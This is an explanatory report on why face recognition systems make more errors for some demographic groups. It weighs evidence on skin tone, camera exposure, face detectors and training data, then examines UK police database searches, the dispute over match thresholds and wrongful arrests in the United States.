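The groups can differ in face shape, hairstyle and make-up, in the lighting and camera settings of their photographs, and in how many of their faces developers used to train the software.

Research on men and women shows how one of these factors, the visible area of the face, can produce a gap in error rates. In police-style photographs, the face fills 45 to 70 per cent of the picture for most men but only 25 to 45 per cent for most women, partly because women's hair covers more of it. In *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Vítor Albiero and colleagues masked the edges of the images and paired each woman's photograph with a man's that showed a similar area of face. Before this step, Black and white women had higher false non-match rates than men. Afterwards, women's false non-match rates were the same as men's or slightly lower,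 but women still had more false matches.

Skin tone and camera settings can cause an error together. If a camera underexposes dark skin, the same person with lighter skin would have got a better photograph, so skin tone is a cause of the resulting error, even though a better camera would prevent it. But if software confuses African faces because its developers trained it on few of them, lightening the skin in a photograph might not help, so skin tone may not be a cause of those errors.

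### Cameras and dark skin

Cameras can lose detail in dark faces partly because they record only a limited range of brightness at once. Some colour-calibration charts also cover dark skin poorly. In *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design*, Vemury and Sirotin (2022) reported instrument readings from more than 1,000 volunteers, whose facial skin ranged in lightness from 23 to 66. The skin patches on a classic calibration chart range only from 36 to 65, while those on an extended chart range from 25 to 85, which is far lighter than any face they measured.

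Measured skin lightness can vary a great deal between cameras. Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy* (2022) reports that one person, photographed on the same day in the same light, had a measured lightness anywhere from 30 to 71 depending on the camera. That spread is about as wide as the range of skin lightness among all the volunteers.

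The best evidence that skin tone affects recognition comes from tests by the US Department of Homeland Security, in which volunteers use commercial systems at a simulated checkpoint. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) analysed 11 systems that had each photographed 363 people. Darker skin was associated with slower image capture and with lower similarity scores between photographs of the same person. Skin reflectance predicted both capture speed and similarity scores better than self-reported race did, and had a larger overall effect than gender, age, glasses or height.

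Every system's photographs went through the same matching algorithm, so differences between systems came from how they captured the images. Unlike the effects of the other factors, the effect of skin reflectance varied from system to system. It almost disappeared for the most accurate one. Face shape cannot easily explain this, because every system photographed the same volunteers.

Sirotin and Vemury (2021) extended the analysis to 148 combinations of camera and algorithm. For each, they started with eight possible predictors of same-person scores and kept only those that improved the statistical model. Face lightness stayed in 61 per cent of the models and race in 6 per cent.

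This does not prove that skin tone was the cause. An instrument reading is more detailed than a racial category, so it may also carry more information about facial features that tend to accompany dark skin. A comparison within racial groups is more persuasive. According to Vemury and Sirotin, scores varied with skin tone among Black volunteers but not among white ones. Underexposure would produce this pattern, since most white volunteers had a lightness of at least 50 while Black volunteers covered a much wider range. Darker- and lighter-skinned Black volunteers may still have differed in their facial features.

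A lower score causes an error only if it falls below the match threshold. In the 2021 tests, the median system correctly identified 97 per cent of lighter-skinned people and 93 per cent of darker-skinned people. The best systems identified more than 98 per cent of every group, while the worst had a gap of 10 percentage points by skin tone. Glasses were a problem for 96 per cent of the models in a report on 158 combinations, and darker skin lowered scores in 57 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain* (2023). Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023) reports that in another round of tests, most errors came from the cameras, not the matching algorithms.

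### Faces that software fails to find

Skin tone can matter before matching begins. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, tested 624 volunteers on two kiosks that operators were preparing to use for travel checks. System A failed to get a usable photograph of two people, and System B failed with 44. System B failed with 17.7 per cent of the darkest-skinned group and nobody in the lightest-skinned group.

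System B found faces with a method from OpenCV, a free software library that developers download over half a million times a day. To check whether this method was the problem, the researchers ran three free face detectors on System A's photographs and on carefully posed enrolment photographs of the same people. The table shows the percentage of faces each detector missed.

| Photographs | Older OpenCV detector | Dlib detector | Newer neural network |
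|---|---|---|---|
| Posed enrolment | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| System A kiosk | 8.36 | 4.02 | 0.00 |

For the older OpenCV detector on the kiosk photographs, the fitted equation for someone without glasses or a head covering was

log(p / (1 − p)) = −4.00 − 1.00 × z

Here p is the probability of missing the face and z is the person's skin lightness, measured in standard deviations from the average. For the darkest volunteer, z was −2.87, so the right-hand side is −1.13 and p is about 24 per cent. For the lightest, z was 1.89 and p is about 0.3 per cent. The figure for the darkest skin has a standard error of 8 percentage points, because few people were at that end of the range.

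The statistical procedure kept skin lightness in the model and dropped race, but it penalized race more heavily. It compared models by the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty of about 6.4 for each estimated parameter in a sample of this size. Lightness needed one parameter, while race, with three categories, needed two. Dropping race therefore does not show that facial features were irrelevant.

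The comparison of detectors is stronger evidence. The newer detector found every face in the same photographs, so dark skin did not make detection impossible. The failures came from the combination of dark skin, an older detector and photographs taken in a hurry. A developer who tested only posed photographs would not have seen them.

Results at US airports also vary between systems. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that a prototype for the PreCheck lanes captured faces only 88 to 97 per cent of the time, with lower rates for darker-skinned volunteers. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that the units used for ordinary identity checks worked more than 99 per cent of the time in tests with over 1,600 volunteers, and that results did not vary significantly by skin tone.

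### False matches among Black men

None of these experiments measured false matches. Krishnapriya and colleagues tested whether skin tone affects them by comparing only Black men, so that race and sex did not vary. They ran two recognition systems on 36,838 police-style photographs of 8,850 men.

For each system, they sampled pairs of photographs of different men from two parts of the score range. One sample had scores just above the threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, so the system would wrongly match these pairs. The other came from the middle of the range, where a false match is very unlikely. Raters then judged the skin tone in each photograph without knowing which sample it came from.

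If darker skin caused false matches, darker faces should be commoner in the first sample. Suppose a share p of all pairs show darker faces, and those pairs are r times as likely as others to score near the threshold. Their share of the pairs near the threshold is then

pr / (pr + 1 − p)

If half of all pairs show darker faces and r is 2, their share rises from 50 per cent overall to 67 per cent near the threshold. The researchers found almost no change. Type V was the most common rating in both samples, followed by IV, VI and III. A second experiment, with colour-corrected photographs and six raters, gave the same result.

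With 500 pairs in each sample, as in the ArcFace comparison, chance alone could produce a difference of about 6 percentage points. The experiment would probably have detected a doubling of the risk, but it could have missed an increase of a quarter or less, especially since raters often disagree about skin tone. It shows that, among Black men, those with the darkest skin are not much more prone to false matches than the rest. It does not compare dark skin with very light skin, because the sample included almost no one with type I or II skin. The experiment also included no women and did not test false rejections.

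One result suggests that skin tone still plays some part. Pairs of men with the same skin tone were more common near the threshold than in the middle of the range. The software may treat a shared tone as a sign of shared identity, or two photographs may look alike because of similar lighting. Either way, similar tones seem to raise the score whether they are light or dark. In a group spread evenly over six tones, about 17 per cent of pairs share a tone, compared with 50 per cent in a group split evenly between two. The second group could therefore have more false matches even if both its tones were light.

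Shared race and gender have a similar effect. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial face recognition algorithms and one iris recognition algorithm. Biometric Update reports that the face algorithms gave higher similarity scores to pairs of different people who shared a race or gender, but the iris algorithm did not. Earlier work by the same group found that Black men under 40 had more false matches than white men of that age, but Black men aged 40 and over had fewer. Skin tone alone is unlikely to explain a gap that reverses with age.

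Some evidence does link errors to skin tone. In a study of celebrity photographs cited by Krishnapriya and colleagues, Boyu Lu and colleagues found that recognition generally got worse as skin darkened, although the darkest of six groups did better than the second darkest. But photographs gathered from the web vary widely in lighting and pose. The people who rated skin tone may also have recognised the celebrities and been influenced by knowing their race.

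### Underexposed and overexposed faces

In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) tested whether badly exposed photographs cause false matches. They measured skin brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 in 127,319 police-style photographs. The average was 139 for Black men, 144 for Black women, 188 for white men and 191 for white women. These values come from the finished photographs, so they reflect both skin tone and lighting.

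A photograph that is too dark or too bright has less variation across the face, which gives the software less information to tell people apart. In one example, two different people had a similarity score of 0.005 in well-exposed photographs and 0.339 in underexposed ones.

The table shows how many false matches ArcFace and a commercial system made per 100,000 comparisons between different people. "Extreme" means both photographs were strongly overexposed (for white people) or strongly underexposed (for Black people). Each system's threshold gives a false match rate of about 1 in 10,000 for white men overall.

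| Group | ArcFace, middle brightness | ArcFace, extreme | Commercial, middle brightness | Commercial, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9.6 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 16.6 |
| White women | 35.9 | 101.4 | 52.8 | 92.1 |
| Black men | 37.4 | 46.2 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Black women | 327.3 | 518.8 | 26.3 | 28.5 |

Bad exposure raised the false match rate in every group. Overexposure raised it at least as much for white faces as underexposure did for Black faces. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the light for each person. They suggest a target brightness of 160 to 205. About 60 per cent of the photographs of white people fell within that range, compared with 24 per cent of those of Black men and 28 per cent of those of Black women.

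They conclude that unequal image quality appears to explain part of the difference in accuracy between groups. Their figures give little support to this for false matches, because removing the badly exposed photographs does not shrink the gap in either sex. If we average ArcFace's rates over all the brightness combinations they list, weighted by the number of pairs, Black men have 36 false matches per 100,000 and white men 10, a ratio of 3.6. Among pairs of middle brightness alone, the ratio is 3.9. For women, the ratio is about 8 overall and 9 at middle brightness.

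The middle brightness band covers 70 per cent of the photographs, and Black faces were probably darker than white ones even within it. Matching brightness more closely might reduce the gap somewhat. But brightness could hardly explain the difference between Black women and Black men. Their photographs had nearly the same average brightness, yet ArcFace's false match rate at middle brightness was almost nine times as high for the women.

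The commercial system's results also count against the idea that dark skin causes false matches. On the same photographs, it had fewer false matches for Black men than for white men, and fewer for Black women than for white women, so the direction of the gap must depend on the software. Wu and colleagues could not explain the reversal because they did not know how the company had trained the system or whether the training had included these photographs.

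The figures also suggest that similar skin tones within a group are not the main cause of the racial gap. Brightness varied less among photographs of white people, with a standard deviation of about 25 compared with 32 or 33 for Black people. If uniform brightness were the main cause of false matches, ArcFace should have confused white people more often than Black people.

### Editing skin tone in photographs

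A more direct method is to change the skin tone in a photograph and keep everything else the same. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) used this method to study gender classification, the task that Gender Shades had audited. The team, mostly at IBM, tested IBM's classifier on 1,204 photographs that closely resembled the audit's photographs of parliamentarians.

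They found that light and dark skin in these photographs differed almost entirely in brightness rather than hue, which let them lighten or darken faces in two ways. One method shifted the brightness of every pixel by the same amount. The other rearranged the brightness values to match those of a chosen skin tone, which looked more natural. The classifier scored each face from 0 to 1 for being male, with 0.5 as the dividing line.

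Lightening the skin usually made little difference. The scores of 87 per cent of darker-skinned women changed by no more than 0.1 with the simpler method, as did those of 77 per cent with the more natural one. Lightening corrected the labels of only 5 of the 212 darker-skinned women with the simpler method and 9 with the other. Darkening the skin of the lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with the simpler method and two with the other.

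Skin tone probably caused some of the errors but not most. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type has a minimal effect, but most of the 212 women were already labelled correctly, so lightening their skin had no error to correct. They count 33 misclassified darker-skinned women, so lightening corrected between about 15 and 27 per cent of the errors. The more natural lightening method also moved the average score slightly towards "female", by an amount unlikely to be due to chance.

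The experiment also does not test whether the camera contributes to the errors. Lightening a finished photograph cannot restore detail lost to underexposure, so any errors caused by that loss would persist in the edited version.

Hair length explained part of the gap. The classifier was right for 92 per cent of darker-skinned women with long hair and 75 per cent of those with short hair. In the photographs, 72 per cent of darker-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46 per cent of lighter-skinned women. Giving both groups the same mix of hair lengths would reduce the 15-percentage-point gap by roughly 4 points. When the team trained other classifiers and cropped the hair out of the test photographs, a gap of at least about 14 points remained.

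They then used a method that searches for the smallest part of an image that is enough to produce a given label. For women it often highlighted the lips, eyes and cheeks, perhaps because the training photographs showed celebrities wearing make-up. This is a plausible explanation for the remaining errors, but the team did not test it by adding or removing make-up.

### Synthetic faces

Editing hair or face shape by hand is much harder than editing skin tone. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) calls the IBM study a "notable exception" to the usual practice of comparing groups, and proposes generating artificial faces so that experimenters can change any feature separately.

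In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) applied this idea to recognition. They started with 100 artificial faces and made six versions of each, a man and a woman for each of three apparent races (Black, white and East Asian). They then varied pose, lighting, age and expression in the same way for every version, producing 10,200 images. Because the images did not show real people, nine people judged whether each pair of faces looked like the same person. Three open recognition systems were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones.

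Unequal lighting cannot easily explain this result, since every group had the same lighting. However, the experiment does not isolate skin tone, because changing a face from white to Black altered both its shape and colour. The lower accuracy for East Asian faces also suggests that something besides skin darkness was involved.

Artificial faces can introduce their own bias if the image generator makes members of one group look too much alike. The human judges saw no significant difference between groups in how similar the faces were, but later work with other generators found this kind of problem.

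### False matches in a forensic system

*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, November 2026) tested seven open recognition systems and System C, a commercial system used in forensic practice, using both artificial and real faces.

On 65,351 real photographs of adults from the FairFace collection, System C had its highest false match rate on Indian faces, at 2.5 times the median group's rate. Southeast Asian faces were next at 2.1 times, and Black faces were at the median. If darker skin alone caused false matches, Black faces should have had the highest rate, because people of African descent have darker skin on average than people from South or Southeast Asia.

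Tests of six of the open systems on two other collections, BFW and RFW, gave a different order. The table shows each group's false match rate relative to the median group in the System C column and relative to the average in the other two.

| Group | System C, FairFace | Open systems, BFW | Open systems, RFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 2.5 | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| East Asian (BFW and RFW: Asian) | 1.2 | 1.41 | 1.07 |
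| Black or African | 1.0 | 0.72 | 1.63 |
| White | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

White faces always had the lowest rate, but Black faces had the highest in only one column. Geradts did not run System C on BFW or RFW, so its ranking might also change with the photographs. FairFace also does not record who is in each picture, so some "false matches" could be two photographs of the same person. Geradts removed near-duplicates to limit this, but the ratio between the highest and lowest groups' rates rose from 8.7 to 15.7 when he changed the cut-off for removing them.

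To test the effect of image quality, Geradts generated 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups and showed them in passport photographs, simulated security-camera stills and video. Results hardly differed between the groups in the passport photographs. In the stills and video, false match rates for Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces were double or triple the average, while European faces had hardly any false matches.

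The gap therefore appeared in poor images, but differences in image quality between groups did not explain it. Controlling for image quality, age, gender, glasses, headwear and facial hair reduced the effect of ancestry on different-person scores only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations. The study assigned each artificial person a shade on the Monk scale but did not list skin tone among its controls. Including it could have shown whether darker faces scored higher within the same ancestry group.

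The size of the gaps measured on the artificial faces is unreliable. Geradts had to discard 70 per cent of the West African candidate faces as near-duplicates, compared with 26 per cent of the Northern European ones. When the faces came from a second image generator, the differences between groups in how far the systems misjudged the strength of a match were roughly half as large.

### Training data

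Training data could explain why the worst-affected group changes from one system to another. A network trained mostly on white faces may learn fewer ways to tell people in other groups apart, so their templates would lie closer together. NIST found that several Chinese algorithms had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which fits this account.

An older study, *Face Recognition Performance*, tested the effect of training data more directly. Training an algorithm on only one racial group improved its accuracy for that group. But algorithms that did not learn from training photographs were also less accurate for Black people, women and people aged 18 to 30, so unbalanced training data could not have caused those gaps.

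Nor does having fewer training images always make software worse at telling people apart. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) compared four recognition systems on Black and white faces. According to Biometric Update, the researchers estimated that one system's training set had five or six images of white people for every image of a Black person, yet it separated same-person from different-person scores better for Black people. A common measure of this separation is

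d′ = (average same-person score − average different-person score) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. Wu and colleagues likewise found that ArcFace had a d′ of 9.9 for Black men and 8.9 for white men at middle brightness. Black men still had more false matches, because both their sets of scores were higher and the threshold was the same for everyone.

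Experiments on gender also show that balanced training data does not guarantee equal accuracy. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes networks trained on different mixes of men and women and tested at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The network trained on equal numbers of each recognised 99.2 per cent of same-person pairs for white men and 97.5 per cent for white women. Raising the share of women to 75 per cent narrowed the gap from 1.8 to 1.0 percentage points, mostly by lowering accuracy for men. A similar experiment with race, holding the total number of people and images fixed, would show how much of the racial gap comes from training data.

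### Rejections without false matches

Skin tone could cause capture failures and false rejections without causing many false matches. When a checkpoint camera underexposes a dark-skinned traveller whose passport photograph is well lit, the two pictures differ in brightness. Wu and colleagues found that such differences lower the similarity scores for photographs of the same person and of different people, which makes false rejections more likely and false matches less likely. With ArcFace, pairs of photographs of different Black men had 17 false matches per 100,000 when one photograph was underexposed and the other overexposed, compared with 37 when both were of middle brightness.

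Underexposure raises false matches only when it affects both photographs. Even strong underexposure raised ArcFace's false match rate for Black men by only about a quarter, whereas the rates for Black and white men differed almost fourfold.

NIST's 2019 results fit this distinction. People of African descent had excess false rejections only in the poorer border photographs, but they had excess false matches even in good police photographs. That would be surprising if underexposed dark skin caused both kinds of error.

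The evidence that skin tone causes errors is therefore good for missed faces and fairly good for false rejections, though in both cases the effect arises through particular cameras and detectors. For false matches, the evidence is against a large effect among Black men, but a smaller one remains possible. A stronger test would be to photograph people of one ancestry at several exposures, measure their skin tone with an instrument, and count the false rejections and false matches with each system.

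## What a false match means in police use

Police forces across the UK use face recognition to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The pictures they search with come from sources such as CCTV and doorbell cameras. A 2025 test of the search software reported separate error rates for Black, Asian and white people but, like NIST's tests, did not record skin tone.

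The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, describes the system in its *Summary* of the test (2025). The database opened in 2011, after an inquiry into the murders of two schoolgirls in Soham recommended a national system for sharing police intelligence. Face searches began in 2013, and by 2025 forces were running about 25,000 a month.

### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a British measurement institute, recruited 401 volunteers for its 2025 report, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. Most came through agencies for actors and extras, and some under-18s came from the police cadets. Of the volunteers, 98 described themselves as Asian, 111 as Black and 168 as white. Each posed for a custody-style photograph and for less formal pictures, including selfies, indoors and outdoors.

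The gallery held about 180,000 real custody photographs of about 116,000 people from London's Metropolitan Police. NPL balanced the gallery by sex and ethnicity, with roughly 30,000 photographs in each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women, and Asian, Black and white men). It then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own custody-style photograph in the gallery and 3,914 with that photograph removed. In the second set, any candidate above the match threshold was a false positive.

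When the right person was in the gallery and NPL applied no threshold, the software ranked that person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, every search for someone not in the gallery would return only wrong people.

The test used easier images than much police work does. The volunteers' faces were in focus and fully visible, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas a CCTV still may be blurred or show only part of a face. NPL notes that police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

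### Errors per 1,000 searches

The software scores similarity, and NPL studied thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 in detail. At 0.8, the false positive identification rate was 0.04 per cent for white subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects. It was 0.4 per cent for Black men and 9.9 per cent for Black women. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software correctly identified 98 per cent of Asian, 91 per cent of white and 87 per cent of Black subjects who were in the gallery.

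The table gives these rates as counts. False positives are per 1,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery, and misses are per 1,000 searches for people who are in it.

| Person searched for | False positives at 0.8 | At 0.85 | At 0.9 | Misses at 0.8 | At 0.85 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 32 | 79 |
| White men | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 95 |
| Asian women | 30 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 31 |
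| Asian men | 53 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Black women | 99 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 99 |
| Black men | 4 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 47 | 170 |

A threshold of 0.85 would have avoided most of the false positives with a modest increase in misses. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 reduced false positives for Black women from 99 to 12 per 1,000 searches, while misses rose from 6 to 20. Raising it further to 0.9 eliminated the remaining 12 false positives but added 79 more misses.

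A false positive rate does not give the chance that a returned candidate is the wrong person. That also depends on how often the person police are looking for is in the database. If q is the share of searches where they are, t the rate of correct identification and f the false positive rate, then among searches that return someone

share returning only wrong people = (1 − q)f / ((1 − q)f + qt)

For Black women at a threshold of 0.8, t is 0.994 and f is 0.099. If half the women police search for are in the database, about 9 per cent of the searches that return any matches return only false ones. If only a fifth are in the database, the figure is about 28 per cent. For white women, it would be below 1 per cent in both cases.

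Some of these rates are imprecise because the test had few volunteers in each group. The rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 per cent. For white subjects, the standard error is as large as the rate itself, as we would expect if a single volunteer had caused every false positive. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. The gap is clearly large, but a few more false positives among the white women could have cut that ratio to 20 or 30.

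Skin tone is a poor explanation for the pattern of false positives. The false positive rate was about 25 times as high for Black women as for Black men, and it was higher for Asian men than for Black men. It was also higher for younger people, at 5.2 per cent for those aged 21 to 29 compared with 0.1 per cent for those aged 42 and over. Misses do not follow a simple order from light to dark either, since Asian subjects had the fewest, followed by white and then Black subjects.

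### Who bears the error

A false match in a database search directly affects someone whose custody photograph is in the database and who happens to look like the person in the CCTV picture. The lookalike may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with, while the person in the picture remains unidentified. A miss also leaves the offender unidentified, which may harm the victim.

Live facial recognition, by contrast, compares passers-by with a watchlist, so a false match leads officers to stop the person in front of the camera. Shaun Thompson, a Black anti-knife-crime activist in London, was detained for 30 minutes after a live system misidentified him. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues report that Thompson lost a legal challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live recognition, and that the judges considered only whether the policy was lawful.

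In database searches, false candidates usually belong to the same group as the person police are looking for. The 99 false positives for Black women therefore mostly affect other Black women. The number of innocent people in each group who become candidates depends on whom police search for as well as on the software.

NPL estimated this effect by reweighting its searches to match the ethnicity and sex of people arrested in England and Wales. The next table compares each group's share of those arrests with its share of the wrong people the software ranked first, at a threshold of 0.7.

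| Group | Share of people searched for | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |

With this mix, about 130 of every 1,000 searches for someone not in the gallery would return a candidate. About 12 of the wrong top candidates would be Black women, although only 10 of the searches would be for Black women. About 38 would be white men, and 692 of the searches would be for white men.

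NPL concludes that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias. When it gave all six groups equal weight, Black women made up 37 per cent of the wrong top candidates, compared with 9 per cent under the arrest mix. But their share of the errors was about twice their share of the searches with equal weights, and about nine times under the arrest mix. Searching for fewer Black women reduces the number of innocent Black women who become candidates, but it doesn't make each search any fairer.

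The number of searches also varies greatly between forces. According to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, the Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 searches of the national database in 2023–24, while Police Scotland ran 3,813. London has a much larger Black and Asian population than Scotland, so the ethnic mix of searches nationally depends partly on which forces use the software most.

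False positive rates also depend on who is in the database. The test gallery held equal numbers from each group, but the national database holds people the police have detained. If its photographs were in proportion to the arrest figures, it would contain about 190,000 photographs of Black women, six times as many as the test gallery, and about 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. With so many more photographs to search, false positive rates at a given threshold would probably be higher for everyone than in the test, and the gap between white men and Black women might be narrower.

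Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, report that the database includes large numbers of people never charged with a crime. Police have also kept photographs that they should have deleted. Computer Weekly quotes one official estimate of "hundreds of thousands" of unlawfully held images and another, from the former biometrics commissioner Fraser Sampson, of "probably several million". Deleting these photographs would protect the people in them from false matches at any match threshold.

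Skin tone could affect a person's risk of a false match even if it did not affect the software's accuracy. Monk found that darker-skinned Black people in the United States were more likely to have been arrested, so they may be overrepresented in collections of arrest photographs and more exposed to false matches.

### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the government published the test. Wilding and Boffey report that the chiefs learned in September 2024 of an NPL review that found more incorrect matches in searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the decision the following month after forces complained about getting fewer leads.

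The higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 to 3,500. Council documents say the change greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 per cent of the correct identifications, but in real searches it removed three-quarters of the results. Many of those results may have been the wrong people, but many could also have been correct, because genuine matches tend to score lower when the picture comes from a poor camera. To show how many useful leads they lost, the police would need to publish how many candidates at each threshold turned out to be right.

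Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question of whether face recognition "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". That suggestion goes further than the evidence, because at 0.85 the software in NPL's test still found 97 per cent of the people it should have found, with few false positives. The result might not hold for CCTV images.

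The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office's summary says the rate of correct matches at the operational setting was over 99 per cent. NPL measured 99.0 per cent at a threshold of 0.8 and 97.4 per cent at 0.85, so if the Home Office was referring to the same test, police were probably using a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. At 0.75, the false positive rate was 38.5 per cent for Black women and 1.6 per cent for white men.

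The Home Office acknowledged when it published the results in December 2025 that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups, but only "in a limited set of circumstances". It asked the police inspectorate to investigate and said police had reissued their training and guidance. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that this was "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

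### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office also bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia and planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. NPL tested it with similar methods and photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* of that test (2025), at some settings the algorithm is highly accurate and has "no significant demographic variation in performance".

That is encouraging, but the old software also had a threshold, 0.85, at which NPL considered the differences in false positives too small to be statistically significant. The police had preferred a lower threshold. The new algorithm will be an improvement if its fairer settings also produce enough correct matches from poor images for police to keep using those settings. The Home Office says it will base the recommended settings on NPL's evidence, but that police can consider changing them nationally as a matter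 of operational policy.

The volunteers included only about 60 Black women, so the test could also have missed a real difference. NPL found no false positives in 3,914 searches with the old software at 0.9, but the true rate could still have been nearly 1 in 1,000.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

A false match can lead to jail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States as of March 2026, mostly of Black people.

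One of those arrested was Christopher Gatlin, whom police accused of a brutal assault after software identified him as a possible match. They had searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and they arrested him without corroborating evidence. He spent 17 months in jail, and it took him two years to clear his name.

The software contributed to the arrest of Gatlin, who was innocent, by putting him on its list of the most similar faces. Such a list will always contain innocent people, and if the attacker was not in the gallery, everyone on this one was innocent. The Federation of American Scientists says police could not have expected a reliable identification from such a picture. A minimum standard for image quality might have prevented the search. A rule requiring independent evidence before an arrest would have kept Gatlin out of jail even after the software's mistake.

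Officers sometimes had evidence that a match was wrong. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Police arrested Robert Williams for theft because the software matched him to a poor surveillance image. In some cases, officers have made suggestive remarks that prompted witnesses to confirm the software's match. Even without such remarks, a witness who picks out the candidate adds little independent evidence, because the software selected that person for resembling the suspect and the witness may be responding to the same resemblance.

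The victims have not all been Black. Police arrested a white grandmother in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent nearly six months in jail, could not pay her bills, and lost her home as a result.

Nine cases are too few to show how much of the racial pattern comes from the software. Black people could be overrepresented because algorithms misidentify them more often, because police search for them more often or hold more of their photographs, or because officers more readily believe a match against them. The count is also incomplete, since people who never learn that a search led to their arrest cannot report it. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests following face recognition searches in their first five years of using the technology, but nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many of those arrests were mistaken.

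Using face recognition more in some neighbourhoods leads to more false accusations there, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for every group. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used the technology to look for suspected shoplifters, mainly in shops in non-white neighbourhoods. Staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators found more false positives in shops serving mostly Black and Asian communities, and later banned the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

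### How well people check the matches

Police defend the searches by saying that a match is a lead and that people, not software, decide what to do with it. In Britain, a trained operator compares the faces first. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and must look for other evidence. The Home Office says that police treat results as intelligence and never act on the algorithm's output alone. It also argues that the searches help police find suspects faster and identify missing or dead people. According to the documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, forces had by November 2025 reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database.

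These checks can prevent many mistakes, but they do not necessarily make the results fairer. If operators rejected 90 per cent of wrong candidates in every group, then at a threshold of 0.8 the 99 false positives per 1,000 searches for Black women would fall to about 10, and the single false positive for white women to 0.1. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but the ratio between the groups would be the same. If the investigating officer also rejected 90 per cent, only one of the ten would remain. But an officer who knows that a trained colleague has confirmed the match may be less sceptical, and if the officer rejected only half, five would remain.

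The Federation of American Scientists notes that algorithms often compare faces more accurately than people do, and that the algorithms' mistakes tend to occur in difficult cases. The wrong candidates in a search of 19 million photographs are the closest lookalikes the software could find, so a reviewer may be unable to tell them from the suspect. Evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as where the candidate was at the time of the crime, is a better check.

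His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which the Home Office had asked to investigate, published its findings in November 2026. Candelario (2026), writing for the face-comparison company CaraComp in *Facial recognition technology*, reports that UK police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74 per cent, or about 215,600, returned at least one possible match to check. The share was 56 per cent before the 2024 change of threshold, although the two figures may cover different sets of searches.

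The inspectors found that officers in some cases placed "excessive reliance on potential matches" without enough other checks. They also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The findings, as Candelario reports them, show that the safeguards sometimes fail, but not how often officers relied too heavily on a match or how many people this has harmed.

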